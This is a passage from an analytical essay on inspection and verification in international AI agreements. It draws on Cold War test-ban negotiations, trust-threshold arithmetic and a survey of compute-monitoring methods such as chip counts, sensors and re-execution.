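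An example with invented numbers shows why the West cared about the difference. Suppose the Soviet Union has 60 unexplained tremors in a year and five are secret tests. Inspectors who choose tremors at random have a 23 percent chance of visiting at least one test if they make three visits, 47 percent if they make seven and 88 percent if they make 20. The period a quota covers also matters, and Kennedy and Macmillan mentioned a quota covering several years. If three visits a year were pooled over five years, inspectors could use all 15 in one suspicious year and have a 78 percent chance of catching a test. The Soviet Union would face the same total number of visits, but inspectors would have none left for the other four years.

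Espionage worried Khrushchev throughout. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles. Thompson thought that concealing his relative weakness probably mattered more to Khrushchev, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversations. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He acknowledged that a tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, but said only that the two sides should be able to work something out.

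When the American envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused even one inspection. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev compared American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away. Yet at the same meeting, to guard against surprise attack, he offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields and ports if the West admitted Soviet ones, though he excluded missile bases. He gave up little by making the offer, but it fits Thompson's view that Khrushchev objected to what inspectors might find more than to having foreigners in the country.

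JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty signed that August left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. The treaty resembles the naval treaties of the 1920s, in which governments limited what they could already watch. The omission also allowed underground testing to continue, and most countries did not agree to end it until 1996.

Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff explains why inspection was so contentious, but not fully why talks stuck between three and seven inspections a year. Moscow had already accepted some exposure, and Khrushchev had told Thompson that the Americans knew where his rocket bases were. Four more visits a year seem unlikely to have endangered the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's embarrassment in front of his colleagues and Kennedy's worries about Congress probably explain more of that gap.

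### When inspection lowers the trust threshold

Inspection can help even if it does not deter an exploitative party. In the treaty example, the second government's trust had fallen to 54 percent after the excess demand, below the threshold of two thirds. Suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the second government to react, so that it gets 1 instead of 0 if it restrains itself while its rival races. Restraint is then worth

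4 × *t* + 1 × (1 − *t*) = 1 + 3*t*.

Racing is still worth 2 + *t*, so restraint is better when *t* is above one half, and 54 percent is enough.

But the same agreement would let foreign inspectors into the second government's own data centres. If the secrets they expose cost it *e* whenever it enters the agreement, restraint is worth 1 + 3*t* − *e*, and the threshold becomes

(1 + *e*) / 2.

| Cost of exposed secrets | Trust threshold | Decision at 54 percent trust |
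|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Restrains |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | Restrains |
| 0.2 | 60% | Races |
| 1/3 | 67% | Races |
| 0.5 | 75% | Races |

Inspection makes agreement easier only while *e* is below one third. Above that, the second government would need less trust to sign a limit without inspections than one with them. At 54 percent trust, it would accept inspections only if *e* were no more than about 0.08, so the clause on copying records could easily prevent an agreement that a chip count would have secured.

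The calculation is slightly too pessimistic if secrets do harm only when an exploitative rival obtains them. The threshold is then (1 + *e*) / (2 + *e*), and inspection helps as long as *e* is below 1. A cautious government will not count on this, because inspectors from a friendly country can leak secrets, and an election there can bring a less friendly government to power.

### What inspectors of AI could check

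*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of technology with both civilian and military uses that make AI difficult to inspect. If outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also used throughout much of the economy and the armed forces, a close look will show them many other things. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a battleship, but its chips, like interwar aircraft factories, can switch between civilian and military work, serving online shoppers one week and training a military model the next.

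MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart separates three things a government might want to know about a rival: where its chips are, how it uses them and what the resulting models can do. Each usually requires more access than the one before. Some ways of finding chips need no permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes these from methods that need the inspected country's consent and from methods that depend on rules about hardware.

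Learning how a rival uses its chips is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks, all of which a cheat would have to defeat. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, some on separate monitoring equipment and the rest on people. A network tap monitors the traffic between chips, which differs when thousands of them work on a single training run. Analog sensors estimate how much computing a site does from physical signs such as power use. Partial re-execution repeats a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match. The table gives a rough assessment of these methods and the simpler ones.

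| Method | What it checks | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists | Little beyond what spies already see | In use, but cannot show what the chips do |
| Chip count | How many chips a site holds | Total computing power and site layout | Possible now, if inspectors get in |
| Analog sensors | How much computing takes place | When and how hard a site works | Needs testing against evasion |
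| Network taps | Whether chips are working together | Data or model weights, unless a device filters them out | Needs secure equipment that both sides accept |
| Partial re-execution | Whether the declared job really ran | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed facility does the checking | Difficult, because repeated runs can differ slightly |
| Certificates from chips | Whether a chip ran only declared work | Little, if the chip is secure | Depends on hardware that both sides trust |
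| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a hidden project | Anything the person knows | Possible now, but unreliable where speaking out is dangerous |

The methods that expose the least tend to be either unfinished or too crude to show what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build many of these tools or test them against determined opponents. With certificates from chips, inspectors would not have to read any code, but China would have to trust what American-designed chips reported. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. Separate devices may be easier to accept because experts from both countries could take one apart before installing it.

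*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. Its ideal, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, is a scheme that shows one party that another is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The paper makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions don't depend on good luck. In April 2026, Harack's *AI Verification* argued that new tools could make rules credible without forcing governments or companies to give up secrets. That would reduce *e* directly, but it is still a forecast, because rival governments have not yet used these tools on each other.

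Governments could also reduce exposure by using a neutral inspectorate that has wide access but tells them only whether a site complied. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for methods to borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the tradeoff, but each side has to believe that it is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it, which Iraq had reason to doubt. METR's evaluators at Anthropic offer little reassurance, because no government has yet asked them to guard military secrets from a rival.

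Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, argues that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naive trust, and cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. An AI agreement based on satellite images and chip counts would be closer to those agreements than one that required inspectors to examine training runs.

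### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race worse

Inspectors can also learn how advanced a rival's AI is, and this may be dangerous even if nobody uses the information to spy or attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger of a disaster grew as teams learned more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to think that skipping a few more precautions might decide the race than a team that knows nothing.

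Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Openness is most likely to raise the overall risk when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly settles the outcome.

Suppose two countries in a race are equally likely to be close together or far apart. If they do not know which, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. If they learn that they are far apart, the chance drops to 4 percent. Information then raises the average risk only if the chance of disaster is above 36 percent when they learn that they are close. This might happen in a highly decisive race, because each side would drop nearly every precaution.

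Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country lagging behind its rival avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the lagging country is not very capable. Inspection results showing that a bitter rival is weak might therefore calm the leader, but results showing that it has nearly caught up could alarm both countries.

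These models describe races without an enforceable limit, so they do not show that checking a limit is dangerous. The danger they identify applies mainly to an agreement that might collapse, because the parties would then resume racing with a much better idea of how close they were. Inspectors can reduce that danger by reporting whether a training run exceeded the limit but not how well the model performed. Governments that want to cooperate on testing, as Bessent has proposed, could similarly exchange test methods before they exchange scores.

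### Wording the demand

In the treaty example, the first government could replace its clauses on entry and records with this:

*Inspectors from an agreed technical body may visit any site that uses more than a stated amount of power, count its AI chips and report only whether the number matches the country's declaration.*

Every part of this clause serves the stated need. The power threshold justifies visiting a military site, because any site above it is large enough to hold a forbidden training run, and it exempts smaller bases. The report contains one fact, so nobody needs to copy records. The clause also applies to the first government's own sites, which gives its officials a chance to check before the talks whether they would accept what they are asking for. The Americans failed to do this over missiles.

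A chip count doesn't show how a country uses its chips, so the draft needs a second step. If the count does not match or a site's power use suggests a large run, inspectors could install a sensor or ask to rerun a sample of the work in a sealed room. The first government would then ask for more access only when it could say which doubt that access would settle. It should also accept some gaps. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, inspectors watched Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, since Iran might have refused an agreement that exposed its bases to American targeting.

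The form of the limit affects how much inspectors have to learn. In 1962 Khrushchev complained that nobody could verify a 30 percent cut in missiles without knowing how many he had. Requiring each country to cut its computing power by 30 percent would create the same problem. A ceiling on the size of any one training run would avoid it, if inspectors can check large runs without counting every chip.

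Governments should also explain the numbers they propose. If the first government wants 12 visits a year, it should say how many large sites it expects to find, what chance of catching a violation it wants, and how it calculated 12 from those figures. The second government could then dispute the arithmetic or offer a better sensor in exchange for fewer visits. Both should confirm their figures in writing before either leader takes them to a cabinet or legislature, because Khrushchev and Kennedy lost months over a number that one side thought it had heard in conversation.

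Narrow wording also makes a refusal easier to interpret. Suppose the first government is 60 percent confident that the second is security-seeking, and that 70 percent of security-seeking governments and 90 percent of exploitative ones would refuse to open every site and hand over their records. A refusal would lower the first government's confidence only to 54 percent, because security-seeking governments have secrets too. The request would also have shown the second government that the first wanted its records. Few security-seeking governments would refuse a reciprocal chip count, so refusing one would be much stronger evidence of exploitative intent.
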